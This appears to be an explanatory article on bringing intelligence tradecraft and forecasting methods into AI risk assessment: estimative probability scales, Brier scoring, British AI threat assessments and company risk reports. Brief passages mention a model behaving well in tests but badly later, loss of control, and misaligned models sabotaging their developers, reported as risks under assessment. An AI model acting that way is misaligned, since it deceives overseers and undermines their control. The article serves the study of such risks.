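# Intelligence analysis methods in AI risk assessment

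## How intelligence methods reached AI risk work

Intelligence analysis means judging hidden facts and future events from partial evidence, for someone who has to make a decision. An analyst might have to judge, before there is proof, whether a foreign government is secretly building a weapon or will invade a neighbour this year. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) divides the job into forming judgements, preparing forecasts and generating insights. American analysts tell officials what is probably true and how sure they are, but do not recommend policy.

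People who assess the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have a job similar to that of intelligence analysts. They want to know how close a rival country's laboratories are to a new capability, whether a criminal group could use a model to build a biological weapon, or whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave badly later. Much of the evidence is secret or does not exist yet, but governments and companies have to decide anyway. Since the late 2010s, people and institutions from the intelligence world have brought in *analytic tradecraft*, the methods and standards that intelligence analysts use to reach and express judgements. They have also brought in forecasting research that US intelligence agencies paid for, which has a different history from tradecraft and much better test data.

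### The American reforms

US intelligence agencies put their analytic standards in writing after they failed to give effective warning of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then wrongly told the government that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Congress responded with the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which has sections on alternative analysis, analytic integrity and objectivity. Under the integrity section (*50 USC 4031a*), reviewers of intelligence reports should ask whether analysts expressed their uncertainty properly, separated the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and, where appropriate, included alternative analyses.

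In 2005 the WMD Commission, which investigated the Iraq case, concluded that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments". The agencies had collected little good information, made serious errors in analysing it, and failed to make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions. An official reading an assessment cannot detect that last fault, because a confident sentence reads the same whether the analyst has a photograph of the missile or has guessed that there must be one.

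The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued its first analytic standards in 2007. In January 2015 it replaced them with a new version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), which it has since amended. The directive contains nine tradecraft standards. Under the directive, analysts should describe the quality of their sources and state the assumptions their arguments depend on. They should name indicators, meaning developments that would change the judgement if detected. They should weigh alternative hypotheses, particularly where an unlikely event would have severe effects. They should also explain how a judgement differs from their previous one, and they may not avoid a difficult judgement for fear of being wrong.

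ODNI requires agencies to train their analysts in the standards every year, review finished reports against them, and appoint someone to hear analysts' concerns about how colleagues apply them. But the directive has no procedure for scoring judgements against what happened. Although accuracy is one of the nine standards, a reviewer could still give high marks to a well-argued report that later proved wrong.

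Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found a similar gap. The agencies were strongly promoting *structured analytic techniques*, which are set procedures for making an analyst's assumptions, evidence and alternatives explicit, but had made little effort to find out whether they improved the analysis. In a limited sample of intelligence publications, they found that the minority using these techniques covered a broader range of outcomes and implications than the rest. That is mildly encouraging, though an analyst can list more outcomes without getting better at predicting which one will happen.

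### Risk, confidence and the scoring of forecasts

Intelligence analysts use *risk* for any exposure to harm and *threat* only for harm from an actor with intent, though the two words are close to synonyms in ordinary speech. A spy who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, is a threat. A medical chatbot that recommends the wrong dose is a risk but not a threat, because no one intends the harm. *Loss of control*, a situation in which an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily regain it, is harder to classify because people disagree about whether a machine can have anything like intent.

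Analysts also separate how likely an event is from how much they know about it. *Analytic confidence* is the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can give a 50% chance of heads with high confidence. Someone asked whether an unfamiliar minister will resign this year might also answer 50%, but with low confidence, since one good report could move the figure to 10% or 90%. To keep readers from confusing the two, ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. It also ties the words for likelihood to fixed ranges of probability.

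A single probability forecast is hard to check. If an analyst gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, the analyst may have been wrong or just unlucky. With many forecasts, a reader can check *calibration*, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

Forecasters commonly start from a *base rate*, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. According to *Forecasting Best Practices*, published by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, Joseph Matveyenko uses historical data to establish a base rate and then builds quantitative models on it. He had the top accuracy score over five months of a small tournament run by RAND. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so forecasters have to choose a comparison, such as nuclear accidents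 or pandemics. Two sensible people can choose different comparisons and reach very different estimates.

Good calibration does not make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. The *Brier score* takes account of both things, calibration and the ability to tell one case from another. For a yes-or-no question it is

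(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The scorer averages this over all the questions, and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a convenient mark to beat.

Squaring the error makes a forecaster's honest belief the best answer to give. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average. A forecast of 90%, which is overconfident by twenty points, scores 0.25, the same as answering 50% to everything.

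The score is much less informative for rare events. If one in a hundred events of some kind happens, a forecaster who says 0% every time averages 0.01, and a forecaster who correctly says 1% averages 0.0099. It would take an enormous number of questions to tell the two forecasters apart, and many of the AI risks that worry people most are both unprecedented and improbable in any given year.

### From the agencies to AI policy

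Jason Matheny's career is the best-documented route by which this work reached AI. Matheny, who trained in public health and economics, was working on HIV prevention in India when news broke that scientists had synthesised the polio virus. RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022) recounts how he began reading about biotechnology and risk, wrote to Andrew Marshall, the head of a Pentagon office that had taken an early interest in the subject, and got a meeting. In 2009 he joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence agencies' research funder, where he conceived and managed a large forecasting tournament. He became IARPA's director on 3 August 2015 (ODNI, 2015).

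In January 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy recommended a five-year, $55 million grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, with Matheny in charge. Matheny said the center was starting with AI because demand for policy analysis on the subject had "grown much faster than the supply" (Georgetown University, *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*). He moved to the White House in 2021 to lead policy on technology and national security. He became president of RAND on 5 July 2022 (RAND 2022) and still held the post in 2026.

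The experience Matheny brought from government was mainly in running forecasting experiments. IARPA, where he worked, funds research and does not write intelligence assessments for the president. He was also worried about dangerous technologies before any agency employed him, so it would be too simple to call this an export of spy methods to AI.

The rest of CSET's founding team had mixed backgrounds, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Dewey Murdick, the first director of data science, had managed programmes and co-directed an office at IARPA. He later led CSET and has since left that post. William Hannas, the lead analyst, had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) unit that works from open sources. Others came from law, academia and Open Philanthropy's staff.

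RAND also recruited people with intelligence backgrounds. Jeff Alstott, founding director of its Technology and Security Policy Center, had been an IARPA programme manager whose portfolio included AI, analytic methods and technology forecasting, and had helped lead intelligence working groups on AI, according to SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025), a profile on a Singaporean government site. He too spent time at the White House between IARPA and RAND. RAND has since set up the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, which builds on the work of Alstott's centre and a sister centre. Kyle Kilian spent more than a decade in defence and intelligence, then worked on AI risk at two small nonprofits, the Transformative Futures Institute and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, before joining RAND as an AI and information security analyst, according to Foresight Institute's *Kyle Kilian*.

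AI companies have also hired from the agencies, but for other purposes. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic had hired former intelligence staff to guard against spies and leaks among its own employees. Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) said the council's purpose was to help the United States and its allies keep a technological advantage and to find useful applications in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis.

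These appointments are good evidence that the companies fear spies and want government partners, but only weak evidence that anyone there uses intelligence methods to estimate the dangers of AI. Moves from intelligence agencies to government AI institutes are harder to trace publicly, and the evidence that intelligence methods influenced those institutes comes mostly from documents that governments publish.

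### Methods people carried and methods people read about

Someone's move from intelligence to AI risk work doesn't by itself show that their methods moved too, but for forecasting tournaments the link is easy to show. According to RAND, CSET set up a public forecasting platform under the man who had run IARPA's tournament. The platform then moved to the University of Maryland and later to RAND, which has now closed it and keeps an archive of the results.

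Other methods can spread without staff changing jobs. ICD 203 is public, so anyone writing about AI can easily copy its table of probability words, but without the yearly training, the outside reviewers or the official who hears complaints about bias. If the resulting judgements turn out badly, the partial copying may be as much at fault as the original method. Staff who move into AI risk work also bring subject knowledge, contacts and a sense of which dangers matter. Those who have spent years studying Chinese technology or catching spies will probably give more weight to threats from foreign governments.

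Influence also runs in the other direction. Stebbins and colleagues wrote their 2026 RAND paper to persuade government analysts that forecasting methods can support established tradecraft without replacing it. Advocates of forecasting were still making their case to the agencies fifteen years after IARPA began funding forecasting research. The term "intelligence methods" therefore loosely covers at least two things, the written standards that analysts work under and the scored forecasting that some of their colleagues want them to adopt, and a good record for one is not evidence that the other works.

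One remaining question is whether these methods improved estimates of AI risk. Forecasts that have come due can be compared with what happened. Most forecasts of catastrophe have not come due, so the evidence has to come from experiments on the techniques and from the same forecasters' record on shorter-term questions.

The other question is whether the methods, or the people who brought them, narrowed attention to the *state adversary*, a hostile government or a group working for one. Open Philanthropy raised this concern when it made the CSET grant. It wrote that national security policymakers often focus too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to reduce accidents or "emergent effects", harms such as an arms race that arise from a whole system rather than any single part. It expected some of the most important risks from advanced AI to be of these kinds, and it funded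 a team with strong national security credentials in the hope that policymakers would listen to the team's warnings about them.

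## Words for probability in AI threat assessments

*Estimative language* means words such as "likely" or "remote chance" that analysts tie to stated ranges of probability. The case for it goes back to Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). Kent sat on the board that oversaw America's National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' joint assessments for senior officials. In an estimate issued in March 1951, the board judged that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members the same question, and their answers ranged from about 20% to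 80%.

The board's answers shook Kent more than the official's misreading. The members had worked on the draft together and believed they agreed, but one thought an attack unlikely and another thought it very likely. A committee can easily accept a vague phrase because each member can interpret it differently.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart of words and odds. They first tried to assign numbers to eleven phrases, but saw that the evidence behind most estimates could not support such fine distinctions, so they settled on five bands. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12. The other three were "chances about even" at 50%, "probably not" at 30% and "almost certainly not" at 7%.

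Kent wanted analysts to use the word "possible", without giving odds, for important dangers whose likelihood they had no evidence to estimate, so that readers would know to make contingency plans. This would work only if nobody wrote "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility", because the adjective makes the word sound like a measurement. Kent called the colleagues who resisted his definitions "poets". They thought the definitions gave language a bogus precision, and they pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss the intended meaning however carefully the analyst chose the words. Kent conceded the point, though he deplored it. By 1964 he had dropped the idea of an agreed vocabulary for the agencies.

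Kent wrote the essay after David Wark consulted him about a survey of the same problem. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about the rest.

### The American and British scales

Governments later adopted the kind of vocabulary Kent had failed to get. In ICD 203, the directive on American analytic standards, ODNI gives analysts a choice of two sets of terms and strongly encourages them not to mix them. British analysts use the *probability yardstick* of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). Defence Intelligence developed the original version in the early 2000s, according to the UK Government. The American and British scales both have seven bands.

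| American term | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely, or probable | about 55–75% |
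| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

American and British scales can use different words for the same probability, and they look similar enough that an American could easily misread a British assessment. An American analyst who puts an event at 40% calls it "unlikely", which sounds reassuring, while a British analyst with the same estimate calls it a "realistic possibility", which sounds like a warning.

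The American bands touch, so an event with a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them, at roughly 5–10%, 20–25%, 35–40%, 50–55%, 75–80% and 90–95%. An analyst whose best estimate is 7% has to choose between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely". No term covers a 50% chance, because "realistic possibility" stops just short of 50% and "likely" starts at about 55%. Kent's chart also had gaps, including one between 12% and 20%. Gaps make neighbouring terms easier to tell apart and do little harm to a reader who wants a rough idea. They are more awkward for anyone who wants to score the judgements later, who has to pick a number the analyst never gave, such as the middle of the band.

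The UK Government, in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), defends using words over numbers because a figure such as 55% would look too precise when most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data. The concern is reasonable, but a numerical range addresses it just as well. "Between 55% and 75%" is no more precise than "likely", because the yardstick defines "likely" as that range. The government's better argument is that a fixed list of terms forces analysts to decide what they think, and stops them from writing that something "might happen" and leaving the reader to guess how probable it is.

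### Why analysts state confidence separately

A term from either scale gives the likelihood of an event but not the analyst's confidence in that judgement. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then explain what remains uncertain and, where they can, what would raise the rating. Officials need both the likelihood and the confidence rating to decide when to act. If an attack is likely but confidence is low, it may be worth collecting more intelligence first, whereas with high confidence waiting would gain little.

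American agencies have found it hard to keep likelihood and confidence separate. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for likelihood and letters for confidence in the sources, but later ended the pilot. The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons gave confidence levels without explaining them. ODNI's first analytic standards, in 2007, told analysts to state their level of confidence but did not define the term. In 2013, after senior readers complained, Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance that the two should go in separate statements. ODNI added that rule to ICD 203 two years later. This history comes from a 2019 paper by National Intelligence University staff, which ODNI released in 2024. The staff found that the confusion had continued, that agencies still defined confidence levels differently, and that analysts seemed to choose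 "moderate" by default.

The university's researchers also gave an example of why likelihood and confidence cannot be wholly independent. An analyst can sensibly write, with moderate confidence, that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. But saying that Sylvania will almost certainly invade makes no sense if confidence is low, because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty.

A forecaster who gives a very low probability of AI catastrophe is claiming to know a good deal, even if they mean only to be modest. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance at 3% but thinks new evidence could raise it to 30%. To be consistent, they must put the chance of such evidence turning up at no more than one in ten, since a tenth of 30% already accounts for the whole 3%. If they think the evidence is more likely than that, they should give a higher estimate today.

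### How readers understand the words

A scale helps only if readers understand its terms as intended. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested this for the ICD 203 scale with 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia. Each participant read eight sentences from published American intelligence reports, including a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, participants gave the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the writer meant.

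The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw only the words. Another could click a link to the full scale, and another could see a term's range by moving the mouse over it. The last group saw the range in brackets in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

Wintle and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the overlap between a reader's range and the official one by the total span of the two. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 of 19 percentage points, so agreement is 53%. They also counted how often readers' best estimates fell inside the official range.

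| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words, with a link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| Words, with a pop-up range | 40% | 65% |
| Words, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The overlap figures slightly understate how well readers understood the terms. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–70% has understood ODNI's 55–80% but scores only 40%. Readers' best estimates are a fairer measure, and they show the same pattern. Giving readers a link to the scale hardly helped, mainly because they seldom opened it. Only 47% ever did, and those who did opened it for two of the eight sentences on average. Even in that group, the overlap rose only to 44%.

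Readers disagreed most about the negative terms. Their best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues also asked participants what ICD 203's terms meant to them outside any report. On average, participants gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than ODNI does and "almost certainly" a lower one. People who describe the risk of an AI catastrophe in words usually use terms from the bottom of the scale, where readers disagree more and tend to overestimate the intended probability.

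Readers did worse with the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Wintle and colleagues report an earlier experiment by David Budescu and others, in which readers' best estimates fell inside the official range 21% of the time with words alone, 19% with a table and 30% with numbers in brackets. The IPCC's bands overlap, which probably explains some of the difference. But readers' interpretations also varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change, whereas the 2019 experiment found no link between political orientation and best estimates on intelligence topics. Views on AI risk are also divided, so readers may well interpret the words to fit what they already think, although neither experiment tested that.

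Numerical ranges may make words for probability unnecessary. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* re-analyses the 2019 data and draws on a further experiment with 1,202 people and NATO's scale. Readers matched the intended meaning significantly better when they saw a numerical range, with or without a word beside it, than when they saw the word alone. The paper recommends numerical probabilities. Wintle and colleagues describe an eight-year trial in which analysts at a Canadian intelligence unit put scores out of ten next to their words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts objected at first that numbers would look like scientific measurements, but they became used to them.

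British assessments of AI rely on the phrase "realistic possibility", which officially means 40–50% in Britain. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* (2026) reports the results of an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. Answers for "realistic possibility" had the widest spread. A few careless answers do not explain this, because the published dataset, *CAPphrase*, excludes answers that were very far from a phrase's average. The participants chose to take the quiz and saw the phrases out of context, so the exact spread might be different among officials. But Kent would have expected this result from putting an adjective in front of "possibility".

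### The British scale applied to AI

The British government applied the yardstick to AI in a 2023 assessment, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. Officials drew on intelligence, research and expert opinion, and printed the yardstick at the end. They judged generative AI "unlikely" to fully automate computer hacking by 2025, and open-source models "highly unlikely" to become more capable than the leading commercial ones by then. They also saw a "realistic possibility" that generative AI would speed up technologies such as quantum computing and biotechnology. Because the yardstick gives each term a probability range, readers can check these judgements later, with some care over definitions.

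Some of the gravest statements in the assessment use no term from the probability scale. Officials wrote that generative AI "has the potential to enhance terrorist capabilities", including in weapons development and attack planning, and that it "can be used to assemble knowledge on physical attacks", including chemical, biological and radiological ones. They did use a term from the scale for a more reassuring judgement, that terrorists' dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly remain an impediment" to sophisticated attacks. The assessment does not estimate how likely anyone is to overcome that impediment.

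Kent might have defended this, since it is honest to say only that something is possible when analysts have no basis for odds. But Kent meant the bare word to signal exactly that, and a reader of the 2023 assessment cannot tell whether "could" means that the analysts had no basis for odds or that they preferred not to give any. The government's guidance on the yardstick, published later, warns analysts against terms that "imply a judgement without being clear what it is".

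The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, was more consistent in May 2025. Its report *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* has the yardstick at the front and uses one of its terms in every key judgement. The report rates fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks as "unlikely" before 2027. It gives a "remote chance" that everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by then, and a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, on the stated assumption that defences lag or do not change.

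Precise odds are of limited use when the event is vague. Five of the NCSC's six key judgements contain "almost certainly", including one that AI will almost certainly continue to make elements of cyber intrusion "more effective and efficient". That judgement would be true in almost any plausible future. The yardstick shows how probable an analyst thinks an event is, but the analyst can use it without defining the event. A forecasting tournament would have required a threshold, such as a count of attacks by a given date.

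Neither published assessment has confidence ratings. When the NCSC's analysts wrote that fully automated attacks were unlikely, an official would want to know whether they had good intelligence about attackers' plans or were extrapolating from the models they had seen.

### "Very low" and "low" in company risk reports

Anthropic also publishes judgements about the dangers of its own models, but in a different vocabulary. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered whether a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, might act on its own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. It covered the models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025 and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 rated the overall risk of sabotage "Very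 low but not negligible". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low" in August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

Neither the pilot report's summary nor the February rating attaches a percentage to these words, and "very low" and "low" are not terms on the American or the British scale. A reader who uses the nearest British term, "remote chance", would take them to mean anything up to 5%, which would be very high for a commercial product's contribution to a catastrophe. Another reader might think of one in a million. The change from "very low" to "low" is just as hard to interpret, since it could mean a doubling or a hundredfold increase. Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that the evidence could still plausibly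 support "very low", so the company also seems to have found it hard to place the line between the two ratings.

Risk also differs from probability. People who rate a risk usually combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so a small chance of a disaster can count as a high risk. This distinction is easily lost, as when SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had estimated in February that its models had a "very low" *chance* of causing harm of this kind.

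METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. It had an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report for its March review (METR, 2026). In a second February report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion.

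An intelligence analyst would recognise METR's criticism as one about confidence, because it concerns how well the report supports the rating. A risk can be very low even when the published case for that rating is weak, and a single rating such as "very low" does not separate the two. If Anthropic gave a probability range with a separate confidence rating, readers could see how small the company thought the danger was and how good it thought its evidence was.

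### Estimates below 5%

Adopting the British yardstick would make companies' risk estimates clearer almost everywhere except at the bottom of the scale, where estimates of AI catastrophe tend to lie. In a forecasting tournament on catastrophic risks, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, a figure that Lohn (2026) uses in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. The median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as high. In a world of eight billion people, these estimates correspond to 30 million and 240 million expected deaths. A British analyst would call both a "remote chance". The American scale starts at 1%, so it has a term for 3% but none for 0.38%.

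Broad bands at the ends do little harm in most intelligence work. An official deciding whether to prepare for a border clash seldom needs to know whether its chance is 1% or 4%. For harms on the scale of a pandemic, officials do need finer divisions, and the British government uses them in its National Security Risk Assessment. Its authors may set a risk aside if they judge that the reasonable worst case has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next one to two years, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The top of the "remote chance" band is 5,000 times higher than that. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, even the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, comfortably above the threshold. (Small probabilities are easy to get wrong in any notation. The officials who wrote the document converted 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001%, when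 the right figure is 0.001%.)

Other organisations have added bands at the ends of the scale. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, the European Food Safety Authority separates "extremely likely" (95–99%) from "almost certain" (99–100%), and the IPCC uses "exceptionally unlikely" for anything below 1%. A band like the IPCC's would give the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates different words, but it would still cover both 0.38% and one in a million. Wintle and colleagues see some merit in reserving words for the most extreme ranges, because readers interpret the existing terms as less extreme than intended, but they warn that people may struggle to distinguish more than seven terms. The simplest remedy is to print the number itself, such as "0.38%".

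### Belief and plausibility

Printing a numerical probability assumes that the analyst has a meaningful one. Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at CSET, the Georgetown research centre that Jason Matheny founded, doubts that analysts have one for AI catastrophe. Lohn distinguishes randomness, such as not knowing which face of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the faces. Probability handles randomness well, but uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance, because there is no record of similar events and nobody knows how future systems and societies will interact.

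Lohn illustrates this with a die that has three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden ones. Only one face certainly has a star, so the *belief* in a star, meaning how far the evidence supports it, is 1/6. Two faces certainly have no star, which leaves four that might, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. Someone who had to name a probability might say 1/3, the proportion of stars among the visible faces. When nothing is left unknown, all three numbers are the same.

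To apply this to catastrophe, an expert divides a total weight of 1 into three parts: C for the evidence that catastrophe will happen, N for the evidence that it will not, and I for ignorance. Then

belief = C

plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. These last two answers give C and N, and the remainder is I.

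Suppose an adviser puts 0.05 of the weight on catastrophe and 0.60 on no catastrophe, and leaves 0.35 uncommitted. Belief in catastrophe is 0.05 and its plausibility is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. A colleague also puts 0.05 on catastrophe but places the other 0.95 on no catastrophe, so the colleague's belief and plausibility are both 0.05. If a minister asked only how strongly the evidence pointed to catastrophe, both would give the same answer. But the colleague has strong reasons to expect safety, while the adviser has weaker ones and admits to not knowing a great deal. The adviser would therefore think it worth paying for research that might reduce the 0.35, while the colleague would see no point in it because none of the colleague's weight is uncommitted.

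The extra answers can also show what a disagreement is about. Lohn discusses a study in which sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. In principle, both groups could have the same belief of 0.0005, with the sceptics having substantial evidence against catastrophe and the concerned group having almost no evidence in either direction. They would then disagree about the case for safety and about how much anyone knows. Lohn doubts that this fully explains the disagreement in the study, since the two groups also found different arguments for catastrophe persuasive, but nobody can work out how much each difference mattered without the extra questions.

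For a policymaker, this does some of the work of an analytic confidence rating while putting a size on the ignorance. It has several costs. The first appears when someone still needs a single probability. Lohn converts the three weights by leaving out the ignorance:

p = C / (C + N)

The formula gives the adviser a probability of 0.05/0.65, or about 8%. Dividing the uncommitted weight equally between the two outcomes would be just as reasonable and gives 0.05 + 0.175, or 22.5%. The formula also fails when the evidence is one-sided. If an expert puts a weight of 0.01 on catastrophe, nothing against it and 0.99 on ignorance, the formula gives a 100% probability of catastrophe.

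Analysts face further choices when they combine the judgments of several experts. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident that there will be a catastrophe. If the rest of their weight represents ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32, because each has some reason to expect catastrophe and neither has a reason to doubt it. If they place the rest on safety instead, Dempster's rule, a standard method, gives a belief of 0.042. Yager's rule, which counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. The combined belief can therefore vary tenfold with how the analyst treats the weight the experts did not assign to catastrophe. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results and calls this an important shortcoming.

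The method also has no track record. Experts would still be putting numbers on things they know little about, and they have had less practice with these numbers than with probabilities. Someone would have to convert a belief of 0.05 with a plausibility of 0.40 into a probability before giving it a Brier score, so it would be hard to find out which experts were good at assigning these numbers. Lohn says the main reason for the change is to think and communicate more clearly about risk, rather than to be more accurate.

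Lohn considers it an advantage that "belief" and "plausibility" are already ordinary words. Kent's experience suggests this is a drawback, since "serious possibility" was also made of ordinary words and each board member understood it differently. An official who hears that extinction has a plausibility of 0.40 may well remember it as a 40% chance. Plausibility also rises with ignorance. If someone knows nothing about a danger, its belief is 0 and its plausibility is 1, so ranking dangers by plausibility would put the least understood ones at the top. Lohn expects that high plausibility figures may lead governments to act more aggressively on AI. Whether that would be wise depends on whether the ignorance hides a real danger, which the figure doesn't show.

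Reporting belief and plausibility instead of a single estimate makes some decisions harder. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost only if the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. With the adviser's weights, belief is below 10% and plausibility is far above it, so the analysis doesn't settle the choice. A single estimate of 8% would have ruled out the safeguard, but only because the formula dropped the 0.35 weight that the adviser had assigned to not knowing. The minister has to decide how much to spend on protection against that ignorance, and might reasonably pay for research before deciding on the safeguard.

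## How the British forecasts about AI turned out

British officials have published three assessments of AI whose forecast periods have ended or will end soon. Outsiders can therefore compare some of the judgements with events, which is seldom possible so soon with this kind of work. The government's 2023 paper, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, covered about eighteen months. The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered two years. In May 2025 the NCSC published its assessment of AI and cyber threats to 2027, which the minister Pat McFadden presented as a declassified intelligence assessment, according to Tech Monitor.

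### Judgements a reader can check

To check a judgement, a reader needs a recognisable event, a date and a probability. Many judgements in the three papers lack at least one. In 2023 officials wrote that by 2026 synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content". "Could" is compatible with any outcome, and they didn't say how large a proportion they meant. They also wrote that criminals would be "less likely" to create novel malware with generative AI, but didn't say what they were comparing this with.

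Some judgements use a term from the yardstick but could hardly turn out wrong. Officials wrote in 2023 that there would "almost certainly be unanticipated risks". Any risk missing from their list would prove them right, and if none appeared, they could say it was still to come. The warning is sensible advice to keep something in reserve, but the officials should not get credit for foresight when it comes true.

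A table in the NCSC's January 2024 paper shows how much AI would help different kinds of attacker with each stage of an attack. Its four grades, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift", and none of them has a unit. The analysts also saw a "realistic possibility" that some states already had enough malware to train an AI model to write more, but such stockpiles are secret, so only an intelligence agency could verify this.

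The January 2024 assessment also assumes no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" during the two years. Analysts are supposed to state their assumptions, and the NCSC added that this one needed regular review. But the glossary defines transformative AI only as an advanced system with a "transformative impact on society". If a forecast failed, the NCSC could blame a breakthrough, and nobody could show whether one had occurred.

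### A score for the 2023 paper

Four judgements in the 2023 paper are clear enough to score. The scores below use the midpoint of each term's range on the yardstick.

| Event | Officials' term | Midpoint | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies release larger, better language models | Almost certain | 97.5% | Yes | 0.0006 |
| The pace of progress slows | Unlikely | 30% | No | 0.0900 |
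| Open models overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
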